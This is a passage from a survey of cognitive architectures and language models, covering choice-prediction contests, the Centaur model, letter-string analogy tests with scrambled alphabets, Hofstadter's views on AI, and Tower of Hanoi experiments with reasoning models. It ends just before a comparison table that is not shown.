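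Keeping parameters constant also does not limit which rules a modeller can write. Taatgen has objected that modellers typically start from an "empty" architecture and write rules for one task, including general strategies that a real person would bring from elsewhere. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that readers often cannot tell from publications whether an ability comes from the architecture or from code written for one application. Modellers still write rules for one task at a time. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) wrote separate ACT-R programs for choosing between food and drink, recognizing sentences and solving a water-jug puzzle. The water-jug program needs special rules to avoid repeating a position, and it can still go in circles because it does not look ahead.

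Taatgen and van Rijn think the only way to stop modellers from adding hidden degrees of freedom is to make them predict the results before collecting the data.

### Predicting choices nobody had seen

The Technion choice prediction competition worked this way. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) describes three contests about choosing between a sure payoff and a gamble with two possible outcomes. In one, people read a description of the gamble. In another, they sampled both options as often as they liked before making one choice. In the third, they chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw what they earned each time.

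The organisers generated 60 problems at random and published the choices 160 students made on them. They then tested 60 new problems from the same generator on 160 other students, and did not look at the results until the deadline had passed. Entrants had to submit a finished program with fixed parameters. The organisers received 23 entries, eight of them in the contest with repeated choices.

The contests needed different theories because people treat rare events differently when they learn about them by experience than when they read a description. One problem offered a choice between 7.7 shekels for certain and a gamble with a 92% chance of 8.0 and an 8% chance of 0.8. After reading this description, 20% of people took the gamble, but when people learned the payoffs by pressing buttons, they chose it 44% of the time.

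Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Christian Lebiere won the repeated-choice contest with an ACT-R model that works much like the sugar-factory model. It stores each button press with its outcome and the two choices before it. To choose, it recalls the experiences that followed the same two choices it has just made, averages the outcomes for each button, giving more weight to experiences with higher activation, and presses the button with the higher average.

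In the example, the gamble looks better than 7.7 whenever the bad outcome, which occurs 8% of the time, has less than about 4% of the weight in memory. Just after a bad outcome, the memory is fresh and the model avoids the gamble. If the bad outcome hasn't come up for a while, its memory fades and the gamble looks attractive. The model underrates rare events because its memories decay, not because it has a special rule for them.

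The entries' scores show how much a model's accuracy can differ between fitting known results and predicting new ones. The errors are average squared differences between the predicted and actual shares of risky choices, so lower is better. The last column is the estimated number of people an experimenter would have to test to predict the new results equally well.

| Model of repeated choice | Error on published problems | Error on new problems | Equivalent number of people |
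|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R (winner) | 0.0094 | 0.0075 | 32.5 |
| Two-stage sampler (second) | 0.0065 | 0.0084 | 24.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with inertia (third) | 0.0080 | 0.0084 | 24.7 |
| Organisers' own model | 0.0075 | 0.0066 | 47.2 |

ACT-R fitted the published data worst of the four but predicted the new data better than any other entry. Two of its parameters were estimated from the data, compared with seven in the second-placed model, and its decay rate stayed at 0.5. Erev and colleagues report that ACT-R's default settings would have given nearly the same predictions without any fitting. This is the best defense of ACT-R against Roberts and Pashler's criticism, because the model could have failed and its settings came largely from other tasks.

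The organisers' own model, posted in advance as a target to beat, still predicted better. It draws a small sample of past outcomes for each button and always includes the latest one. Erev and colleagues regard it as another version of the same idea, that people rely on a few relevant experiences. The contest therefore supports that idea more than it supports ACT-R in particular.

The new problems also came from the same generator as the old ones, and the students came from the same university. Predictions were much worse when the kind of task changed. The best model of described gambles was as accurate in its own contest as the average choices of 81 people, but on repeated choices it was only as accurate as the average of about 2. Predicting an even split on every problem would have been as accurate as the average of nearly 7.

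The Dynamic Stocks and Flows challenge of 2009, which Lebiere organised with Cleotilde Gonzalez and Walter Warwick, tested models on conditions that differed more from the published ones. People had to keep the water in a tank at a set level while an outside flow kept changing it. The organisers gave modellers data from some flow patterns but did not tell them what the test patterns would be. David Reitter's winning entry, built in ACT-R, chose between exact calculation and rough estimates using its memory of how well each had worked. It was tested on noisy patterns that had played no part in its design, so its success is better evidence of generalization than success on another set of gambles from the same generator would be.

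### Centaur: one model for 160 experiments

Researchers can now train one model on many tasks at once instead of writing a model for each. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published such a model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They started with Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on plain-text records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

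Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on people whose records they had left out of training. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama did, and in almost every experiment it also beat the specialised models psychologists had built for that experiment. They then tested it on experiments that were not in the training data, and it again predicted people's behaviour better than the alternatives. One of these gave a familiar task a new story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Others changed the structure of the task or came from a new area. No ACT-R model has covered a similar range without a modeller writing new rules for each experiment.

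Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued in 2025 that Centaur may have learned a shortcut. Its input includes a person's earlier choices, which are a strong clue to the next one even without any knowledge of the task. Someone who has pressed the left button six times in a row will probably press it again. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested Centaur's grasp of instructions by deleting them or replacing them with an order to give one particular letter every time. A system that followed the new instruction would no longer have predicted the original choices. Centaur's predictions got worse, but on several tasks they were still better than those of the specialised models.

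The tests on new experiments are the best evidence against the shortcut explanation, but they don't rule it out. A tendency to repeat choices carries over from spaceships to magic carpets as well as an understanding of the task would. A clearer test would use new tasks in which each person makes a single choice, leaving no earlier choices to copy. Some of the trouble with instructions may also come from using Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that is much weaker than today's best models.

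A model can reasonably use a person's past choices. The ACT-R model that won the Technion contest also relies on the last two, but its mechanism for using them is explicit, so anyone can check whether it holds in another task. With Centaur, researchers have to find out by experiment. When Surya Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices from start to finish, instead of predicting the next step in a human record, its behaviour diverged from people's. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Facts in ACT-R's memory fade in every task because decay is part of the architecture. Centaur can reread everything in its input, so it would have to learn from the data when a person would have forgotten it.

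## Copycat's puzzles given to language models, 2023 to 2026

Nobody could tell from Centaur's scores whether it had learned the tasks or only a clue to people's next choices. Copycat's letter puzzles allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can reorder the alphabet to create counterfactual tasks, where remembered strings such as abc no longer help. Several groups have run this test on language models, and since 2023 they have disagreed about what the scores mean.

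### GPT-3 against college students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave a new set of letter-string puzzles to GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, and to 57 UCLA undergraduates. The simplest puzzles required making the same change to a second string: if abcd becomes abce, then ijkl becomes ijkm. Harder puzzles added one to three complications of the kind Copycat handles by slippage, such as doubling the letters of the second string (iijjkkll), reversing their order (lkji) or putting an x after each one (ixjxkxlx).

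Overall, GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', and most of the advantage came from the simplest puzzles. Each added complication cut GPT-3's odds by about half and the students' by about a third. GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that carried a change from letters to words, such as "abc becomes abd, cold cool warm becomes ?", where the natural answer ends in "hot". It did worse when the researchers left out a short opening line or wrote the puzzle as a full sentence.

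The researchers also invented digit matrices, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices. In an easy one, the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, which should be 6. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, although the best student got everything right. Webb and colleagues point out that, with digits, the model doesn't have to find objects and features in a picture. As with SME, a person has already done that. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the same effects on the digit matrices with Mixtral-8x7B. Anyone can download that model, which matters because OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3 used in the original study.

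Students clearly beat GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. When the characters and setting differed from the original, GPT-3 was not reliably better than chance. On the problem of treating a tumour with radiation, its answers were more like people's. Given the problem alone, it proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When it was first given the story of a general who divides his army, it proposed several weak rays that meet at the tumour. With two irrelevant stories added, it missed the connection until the researchers told it to consider the earlier stories, as people often do. The problem is famous in psychology, so a model that only repeated its training text might have given the textbook solution from the problem alone.

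Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any training for it.

### Reordered alphabets

Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that nobody outside OpenAI could know what GPT-3 had read. Letter-string puzzles had been in print since the 1980s, and the original researchers had acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss them. In a reply first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, changed the puzzles in two ways. They moved letters by two places instead of one, and they replaced the alphabet with this one, which they printed above each puzzle:

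xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The six kinds of change then look like this:

| Change | Ordinary alphabet, steps of one | Scrambled alphabet, steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the string | abcd → abcde | xylk → xylkb |
| Move the last letter forward | abcd → abce | xylk → xylb |
| Move the first letter back | bcde → acde | lkwb → xkwb |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | ttjqhg → tjqhg |
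| Repair a wrong letter | abcwe → abcde | xlwrt → xlwft |
| Sort the letters | adcbe → abcde | xlfwt → xlwft |

With both modifications, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six. Its scores held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which need only letters already in the string. When Hodel and West showed their variants to the original study's first author, he expected people to find them much harder too. But 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the new puzzles as on the old ones.

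Hodel and West also checked that GPT-3 could handle each modification by itself. Their standard was loose. They took a score of 30% of the original level as a sign that the model could process the change, so a model could lose most of its accuracy to the new alphabet alone and still pass. They also warn against reading too much into comparisons with people, since adults would beat children on these puzzles and that wouldn't show that children cannot reason. By that argument, the drop between two versions of a puzzle is better evidence about the model's reasoning than the gap between the model and the students.

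Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat with Hofstadter, ran a larger study with Martha Lewis. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others made entirely of symbols. They tested 263 people recruited online and three GPT models. The table gives the share of right answers over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

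| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.488 | 0.350 | 0.452 |
| One | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| Two | 0.317 | 0.194 | 0.131 | 0.219 |
| Three | 0.260 | 0.160 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. The gap narrows on the puzzles further down the table because people did badly on those too. Most people failed the puzzles with three complications even with the ordinary alphabet, so those scores can't show whether either group is robust.

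Letter puzzles have no single correct answer, and both teams counted as right the answers that Webb's group had judged best. If fghi becomes fghj and the solver has to change efgh, the expected answer is efgi, but a solver could also read the change as "replace the last letter with j" and answer efgj. Copycat applies the same kind of rule when it turns xyz into xyd. This reading is less abstract but fits the example, and it accounted for a large share of people's errors.

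Other tests from the same period gave mixed results. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a task in which the solver must use the meanings of words to complete a meaningless string. Claude 3 matched people on it, but two other models did not. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) concludes that the models it compared still struggled to transfer an analogy to a new domain.

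### Moved blanks and swapped answers

The GPT models were sensitive to the position of the blank in a puzzle as well as to the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell gave digit matrices to 301 people and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the blank either in its usual place at the bottom right or in a random cell. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 0.810 to 0.477, and GPT-3.5's fell by about as much. People scored 0.715 on the original version and 0.771 with the blank moved. GPT-4 could identify the blank's location in all nine positions, so it could parse the format.

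Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either model, which counts against the idea that they had memorized number patterns. A more likely explanation is that language models write from left to right, and predicting text gives them much more practice at continuing a sequence, as they do when the blank is last, than at going back to fill a gap in the middle.

Lewis and Mitchell tested story analogies with 18 problems that Gentner's group had written. In one, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong one, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they are probably boring. GPT-4 chose the right story 18 times out of 18 when that story came first, and 13 times out of 18 when it came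 second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. GPT-4 averaged 86% over both orders, so reporting only the average would have ranked it above people and hidden its bias toward the first story.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the matching story often followed the original sentence by sentence while the other story did not, which offered a possible shortcut. When they rewrote the matching stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With so few stories, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The drop in people's scores suggests that they may also have relied partly on the resemblance.

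### The counting explanation

The original team, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count along a list to convert letters into positions. Language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. On this view, GPT-4 failed at the counting that comes before the analogy.

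To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One puzzle changed qahv to qahm and asked for the same change to kwbf. GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position in the puzzle's alphabet, counting from zero. The positions changed from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17, so the last letter had moved two places. A second program moved the f in kwbf two places and gave kwbt, which is correct. The researchers had not suggested using code or mentioned positions.

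Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in the published version, report that GPT-4 with code did about as well as their human participants. Without code it scored 21.7%. The code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the two versions. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning helped, but it still did worse than people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time. The distances ranged only from two places back to two places forward, so picking at random from that range would have done better.

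Hodel and West's puzzles were already online when OpenAI finished collecting text for this GPT-4, so they may have been in its training data. Webb and colleagues therefore tried a second scrambled alphabet of their own, and the version with code did just as well on it.

### Does running code rescue the claim?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that the puzzles require counting. To see how bfzt becomes bfzn, a person needs to know only that n comes right after t in the new alphabet, not that t is its ninth letter. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter domain because the domain was meant to bring out general mechanisms of analogy. They had also asked the models which letter came before or after a given letter in each new alphabet. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next one every time and the previous one 97% of the time.

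These results may not contradict the 10.8% in the published reply, because the two tests measured different skills. One required GPT-4 to name the neighbour of a given letter, and the other required it to identify how two given letters were related. The studies also used different versions of GPT-4, and one used less thoroughly scrambled alphabets, so the comparison is rough. A letter puzzle requires the second skill first, because the solver sees t turn into n and has to recognize the relation before applying it elsewhere. Copycat's codelets do this when they build a bond between two letters. If GPT-4 failed at this step, "counting" is too narrow a description of the failure, since recognizing a relation in unfamiliar material is a large part of what an analogy puzzle tests.

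The code does answer one of the critics' charges. Chollet asks whether the system or its developer did the abstracting. Here OpenAI's developers supplied only a general tool for running programs, and GPT-4 turned letters into positions on its own. A model that could only recite familiar strings would not have done that. Webb and colleagues compare it to a person who solves a strange problem by turning it into a familiar one. Copycat does something similar when it reads mrrjjj as one, two, three.

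But the method was unreliable. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It failed nine of the ten puzzles about extending a string by a step of two, each time assuming a step of one instead of using code to measure the step in the example. In the tenth, it measured the step and got the answer right. This is good evidence for the counting explanation, but it also means that GPT-4 did not reliably use code when it needed to.

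It also failed all 20 puzzles about repairing a wrong letter. In 16 of them, its answer followed a different rule that fit the example, so these errors are hard to interpret. Across all the puzzles in the published version, 38% of its errors followed a different rule that fit the example, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one from 2022. GPT-4 with a Python interpreter could handle new alphabets on the simplest puzzles about as well as people recruited online, but GPT-4 alone could not, despite training on far more text than any person reads. None of the puzzles in the reply included doubled letters, reversed strings or the other complications, so they did not test the slippages that made Copycat's puzzles interesting.

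### The same test in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five recent models, with 600 puzzles at each step size:

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two | Weakest change at steps of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extending the string (93%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Repairing a letter (48%) |
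| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sorting (30%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Repairing a letter (3%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Repairing a letter (7%) |

GPT-5.4 has overcome the failure that Hodel and West found in GPT-3. Long and colleagues describe no code tool in their set-up, so the gain probably comes from the model itself and the reasoning it can write before it answers. With steps of one, GPT-5.4's score rose from 89.33% at low reasoning effort to 99.17% at high effort, which took about two more seconds per puzzle. This fits the counting explanation better than the view that language models can't form the relation at all, because a model that can write "t is followed by n" before it answers no longer has to recognize the relation and apply it at the same time.

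Other models in the table remain brittle. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the step went from one to two, falling below the 51.5% that people averaged on these puzzles in Webb's study. It was also the slowest model, at about 64 seconds per puzzle against 11 for GPT-5.4. The human average is itself a low standard, since Webb's group recruited people online and paid them three dollars, while Hodel and West's students handled steps of two without any clear drop in accuracy.

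The very low scores for repairing a letter may be partly due to the scoring. In the example from Hodel and West, xlwrt becomes xlwft because r breaks a run of every second letter. A solver might instead read the change as "replace the fourth letter with f", as GPT-4 often seems to have done. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so a model that always took the literal reading would score close to zero even though its errors were systematic. They did not check whether the wrong answers followed the literal reading.

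They list several limits. They used one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of change, one at a time, and took the human score from the earlier study. They ran the other four models at their providers' default settings, so the table does not compare models given equal amounts of computation. The puzzles had also been public since 2024, and this alphabet may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. A new alphabet is easy to generate, and testing a second one would have addressed that concern, as it did in 2024.

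GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on the 2026 puzzles shows that it can take an unfamiliar order from its instructions and apply a simple rule to it. The puzzles did not test whether it would find answers like wyz or mrrjjjj in a scrambled alphabet, because none of them combined a new alphabet with doubled letters or reversed strings.

### Copycat and a new alphabet

Copycat would fail the same test for a different reason. Its alphabet is fixed in the Slipnet, and it can't learn a new one from the puzzle. In one puzzle, bfzt becomes bfzn, and pdic has to change in the same way. In the scrambled alphabet the answer is pdis. Copycat has no successor link between t and n, so the best rule it could find is to replace the last letter with n, which gives pdin.

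Even if a programmer changed Copycat's successor links to match the new alphabet, the program would fail most of the test. Copycat can change only one letter, so it can't extend a string, remove a letter or sort. It also has no concept of double successorship, so it could move a letter forward two places only by naming the new letter. GPT-5.4 handles all of these without anyone editing it.

Copycat's successor relation works equally well everywhere in the alphabet and in both directions. Language models learn the alphabet from text, which mostly lists it forwards, and weaker models are worse at going backwards. For letters that had moved in an altered alphabet, GPT-3.5 named the next letter correctly 95% of the time and the previous one 75% of the time. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in small open models with the ordinary alphabet.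 After two worked examples, they could mostly move the last letter forward. But when the first letter had to move back, as in bcd becoming acd, one of Google's Gemma models got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the last letter correctly.

### Hofstadter on language models

Hofstadter has commented on language models several times, and his view has moved in more than one direction. In June 2022 he published the essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* in *The Economist*. He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as what fried eggs eat for breakfast. GPT-3 replied that they usually eat toast and fruit. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and wrote that there were no concepts behind them, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He allowed that later systems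 that could see, hear and act might form flexible concepts.

A year later, in Amy Jo Kim's June 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter sounded very different. He recalled writing a program in the 1960s that produced random grammatical sentences. He thought its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. By 2023 he believed that chatbots' words often did, so he felt obliged to say that the words had meaning and that the chatbots therefore had some ideas, some thinking and perhaps a degree of consciousness. He still saw plenty of nonsense, including a supposed proof by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although 4 is a counterexample.

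He also said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach human thought, and he now feared that they would soon surpass people. He cited the defeat of champions at chess and Go, and programs that could translate, answer hard questions and write poetry, but not scores on analogy puzzles. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post about the interview, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

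In the interview, Hofstadter said he was surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals run in only one direction. He had thought that perceiving a situation correctly required signals to run both ways, as they do between Copycat's Workspace and its Slipnet.

In July 2023 a reader sent Douglas Hofstadter a text in which GPT-4, writing as him, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He went through it in *The Atlantic* and called it a travesty, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). Mill's *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery. This is compatible with the interview, since he could find the models both shallow in places and dangerously capable.

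Hofstadter's later letter to another reader is harder to reconcile with what he had said earlier. Marcus had reprinted it by July 2025 in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. The reader believed that language models had become conscious, and Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails. He replied that the passages in them were glib and contained nothing like genuine thinking. He attributed the readers' reaction to the Eliza effect, the tendency to see understanding in a program's words, which is named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. The letter does not retract what he had said about the models' abilities in general, because he was judging texts about machine consciousness, and models are trained on thousands of science-fiction stories about that subject.

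The evidence is less clear on Hofstadter's best-known idea about intelligence. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* concluded that self-reference would be the key to AI. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, says he was one of them, but observes that engineers have since built systems that outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks without building in any self-reference. The systems' ability to discuss themselves was a by-product. Metacat, which monitors its own processing, is a small-scale example of the older view. A language model does read its own earlier output as it writes, so it has a record of what it has tried. Aaronson considers that ordinary feedback, but counting it as self-reference would make the two designs look less different.

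## The Tower of Hanoi, solved by production systems and by reasoning models

Like a letter-string puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi rests on one idea, but the solver has to apply it for dozens or hundreds of moves without a mistake, whereas a letter-string puzzle needs only a short answer. Psychologists have studied how people solve the Tower of Hanoi since the 1970s, and modellers have built models that solve it in both Soar and ACT-R. In 2025 it became the centre of a public argument about whether reasoning models can reason.

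The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of discs on the first, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, first move the $n-1$ smaller ones to the middle peg, then move the largest disc to the third peg, then move the smaller ones on top of it. Moving the smaller discs is the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the number of moves $M$ follows

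$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

### Different strategies, the same moves

Herbert Simon pointed out in 1975 that several strategies solve the puzzle equally well. One is goal recursion, which *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) illustrates with four discs on peg A. The solver wants disc 4 on peg C, but the smaller discs are in the way. Disc 3 has to go to B, which requires moving disc 2 to C, which requires moving disc 1 to B. The solver can move disc 1 immediately but has to remember the other three goals.

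Another of Simon's strategies needs no goals. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disc, always in the same direction around the pegs. On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The right direction for the smallest disc depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. Both strategies produce the same list of moves, so a perfect list doesn't show that the solver has understood the recursion.

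### How a Soar model switched to recursion

Beginners usually rely on guided trial and error, in which they avoid moving the same disc twice in a row or putting a disc back where it just came from. Many later switch to recursion. *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi* (Ruiz and Newell, 1989) models this switch in Soar, using records of three people who thought aloud while solving the five-disc puzzle. Two of them had been treating stacks of small discs as towers to move, and they switched to recursion within a single move. The third rarely mentioned such towers and solved the puzzle without finding the recursive strategy.

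At first the Soar model considers moving only the top disc of each stack. Once it can label a stack as a movable tower, it also proposes moving the tower's bottom disc. The puzzle's rules forbid that while other discs sit on top, so Soar reaches an impasse. It then uses a separate set of rules about moving objects in general to work out what is in the way and where to put it. These rules can handle only two objects, but that is enough, because a tower of four is a tower of three sitting on a disc. If the tower of three can't move either, Soar reaches another impasse inside the first. The recursion comes from this nesting of impasses, not from any single rule.

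Ruiz and Newell gave the model its rules for trial and error, for moving objects and for noticing towers. They added the noticing rules, which supplied the crucial abstraction, at the point where each person had started to notice or use towers. From these rules, the model learned to see towers inside larger towers, and later to make familiar moves without reasoning. Ruiz and Newell did not explain how people come to notice towers, leaving that question for later work.

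The model matched 77% and 67% of the two people's moves on their first attempts, and nearly all of their moves after that. Ruiz and Newell also had move times for one person, which correlated between 0.61 and 0.85 with the model's number of decision cycles on the first three attempts. Most of the moves the model missed were people's errors or their recovery from errors, which it could not predict. Three special-purpose rules imitated particular oddities, such as one person giving up halfway, and Ruiz and Newell counted those moves against the model.

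*Abstracting the tower of hanoi* describes a method for generating abstractions of the puzzle automatically. This shrank the space of possible solutions exponentially, but the practical gain depends on how much of that space a program would otherwise have searched.

### Losing track of a goal

Older versions of Soar and ACT-R kept unfinished goals in a stack, with the newest on top and none ever lost. Altmann and Trafton argue that the stack began as a programming convenience that psychologists came to mistake for a finding about memory. In 2001 Anderson and Scott Douglass had already replaced the stack with ordinary memories that fade, though each goal still pointed back to the one it served. They found that retrieving goals had the greatest influence on how long people took to move.

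Altmann and Trafton removed the pointers as well. In their ACT-R model, the most active goal controls behaviour, so an old goal can intrude on the current one. The model has to spend time strengthening each new goal, and it needs a cue to recover an old one, usually the disc that the last move uncovered.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on data from an experiment by Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere. On four-disc problems that people solved perfectly, the first move took 9.7 seconds on average, the ninth 6.6 and the thirteenth 5.4, while most others took between two and three. The model plans on the slow moves, and each plan has one goal fewer than the last because another large disc is already in place. The model accounted for 99% of the variance in move times on four-disc problems and 95% on five-disc problems. When Altmann and Trafton disabled its memory for goals, the five-disc figure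 fell to 52%.

They then froze the model and used it to predict mistakes, which had played no part in the fitting:

| Discs | Shortest solution | Model's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 moves | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 31 moves | 50.6 | 53.5 |

An earlier ACT-R model with a perfect stack fitted the times equally well but never made a mistake. The test doesn't measure discovery, because Altmann and Trafton wrote goal recursion into their model and the experimenters had steered people towards the same strategy. Even so, people used 28% more moves than necessary with four discs and 73% more with five. The model has the right procedure and makes such errors only because its memory is noisy.

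### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they gave the puzzle to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini, all reasoning models. They also tested Claude without its extended reasoning and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1. They chose puzzles because an experimenter can make them longer without changing the rules. The prompt explained the rules and showed a three-disc solution, and a simulator checked every move in the answer. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong.

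Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect on five discs. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and accuracy soon fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and failed at nine. Reasoning only delayed the collapse. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more.

The researchers then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still began to fail at roughly the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop generalizable problem-solving abilities and were poor at following logical steps. But the result also counts against one version of the missing-abstraction explanation. If the models had failed because they couldn't find the recursion, giving it to them should have helped.

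Shojaee and colleagues used three other puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, usually around the fourth move, though the solution takes only 11. The researchers suspected that larger versions of this puzzle were rare in the models' training text.

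### The replies

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments had measured the wrong thing. He credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs and noted that the models were mostly failing by three pairs.

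Lawsen's second point was that a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 discs but not 13, because each move takes about ten tokens to write. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes above 12 from the revised paper. The token limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *Lost in Context* (2026) used the Tower of Hanoi to measure what it calls "context anxiety", a change in models' behaviour under the strain of long texts.

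However, a model that stopped early would leave a short but legal list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues instead report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight discs and around move 100 with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no model ran out of tokens in a repeat of the test with a 30,000-token limit.

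Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three others did this with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens, though he notes that he ran few trials. The test separates knowing the procedure from carrying it out, but it doesn't show where the knowledge came from. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models had probably read many solutions. Shojaee and colleagues make this last point to defend their decision to forbid tools.

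Another follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still struggled from about eight discs, so the length of a single answer was not the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four discs. They rarely broke the rules but often moved discs back and forth without making progress. They seem more likely to have lost track of a goal than to have misread the positions of the discs.

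On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The difficulty of this puzzle for the model depended more on how hard the right moves were to find than on how many moves were needed.

### The arithmetic of long runs

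If a solver gets each move right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a flawless solution is

$$p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

If a solver gets each move right with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, its chance of completing the shortest solution without an error is 0.77 for eight discs, 0.36 for ten and 0.02 for twelve, even though it applies the procedure equally accurately at every size.

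Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits language models poorly. They propose that small errors in a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier text, add up over a long task until they tip the model into a wrong output. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions, $q$, in which an error can push the output. For $q = 2$, the chance of a correct answer to a task of length $c$ is

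$$1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}.$$

The table compares the two formulas, with $r$ set so that they agree at eight discs:

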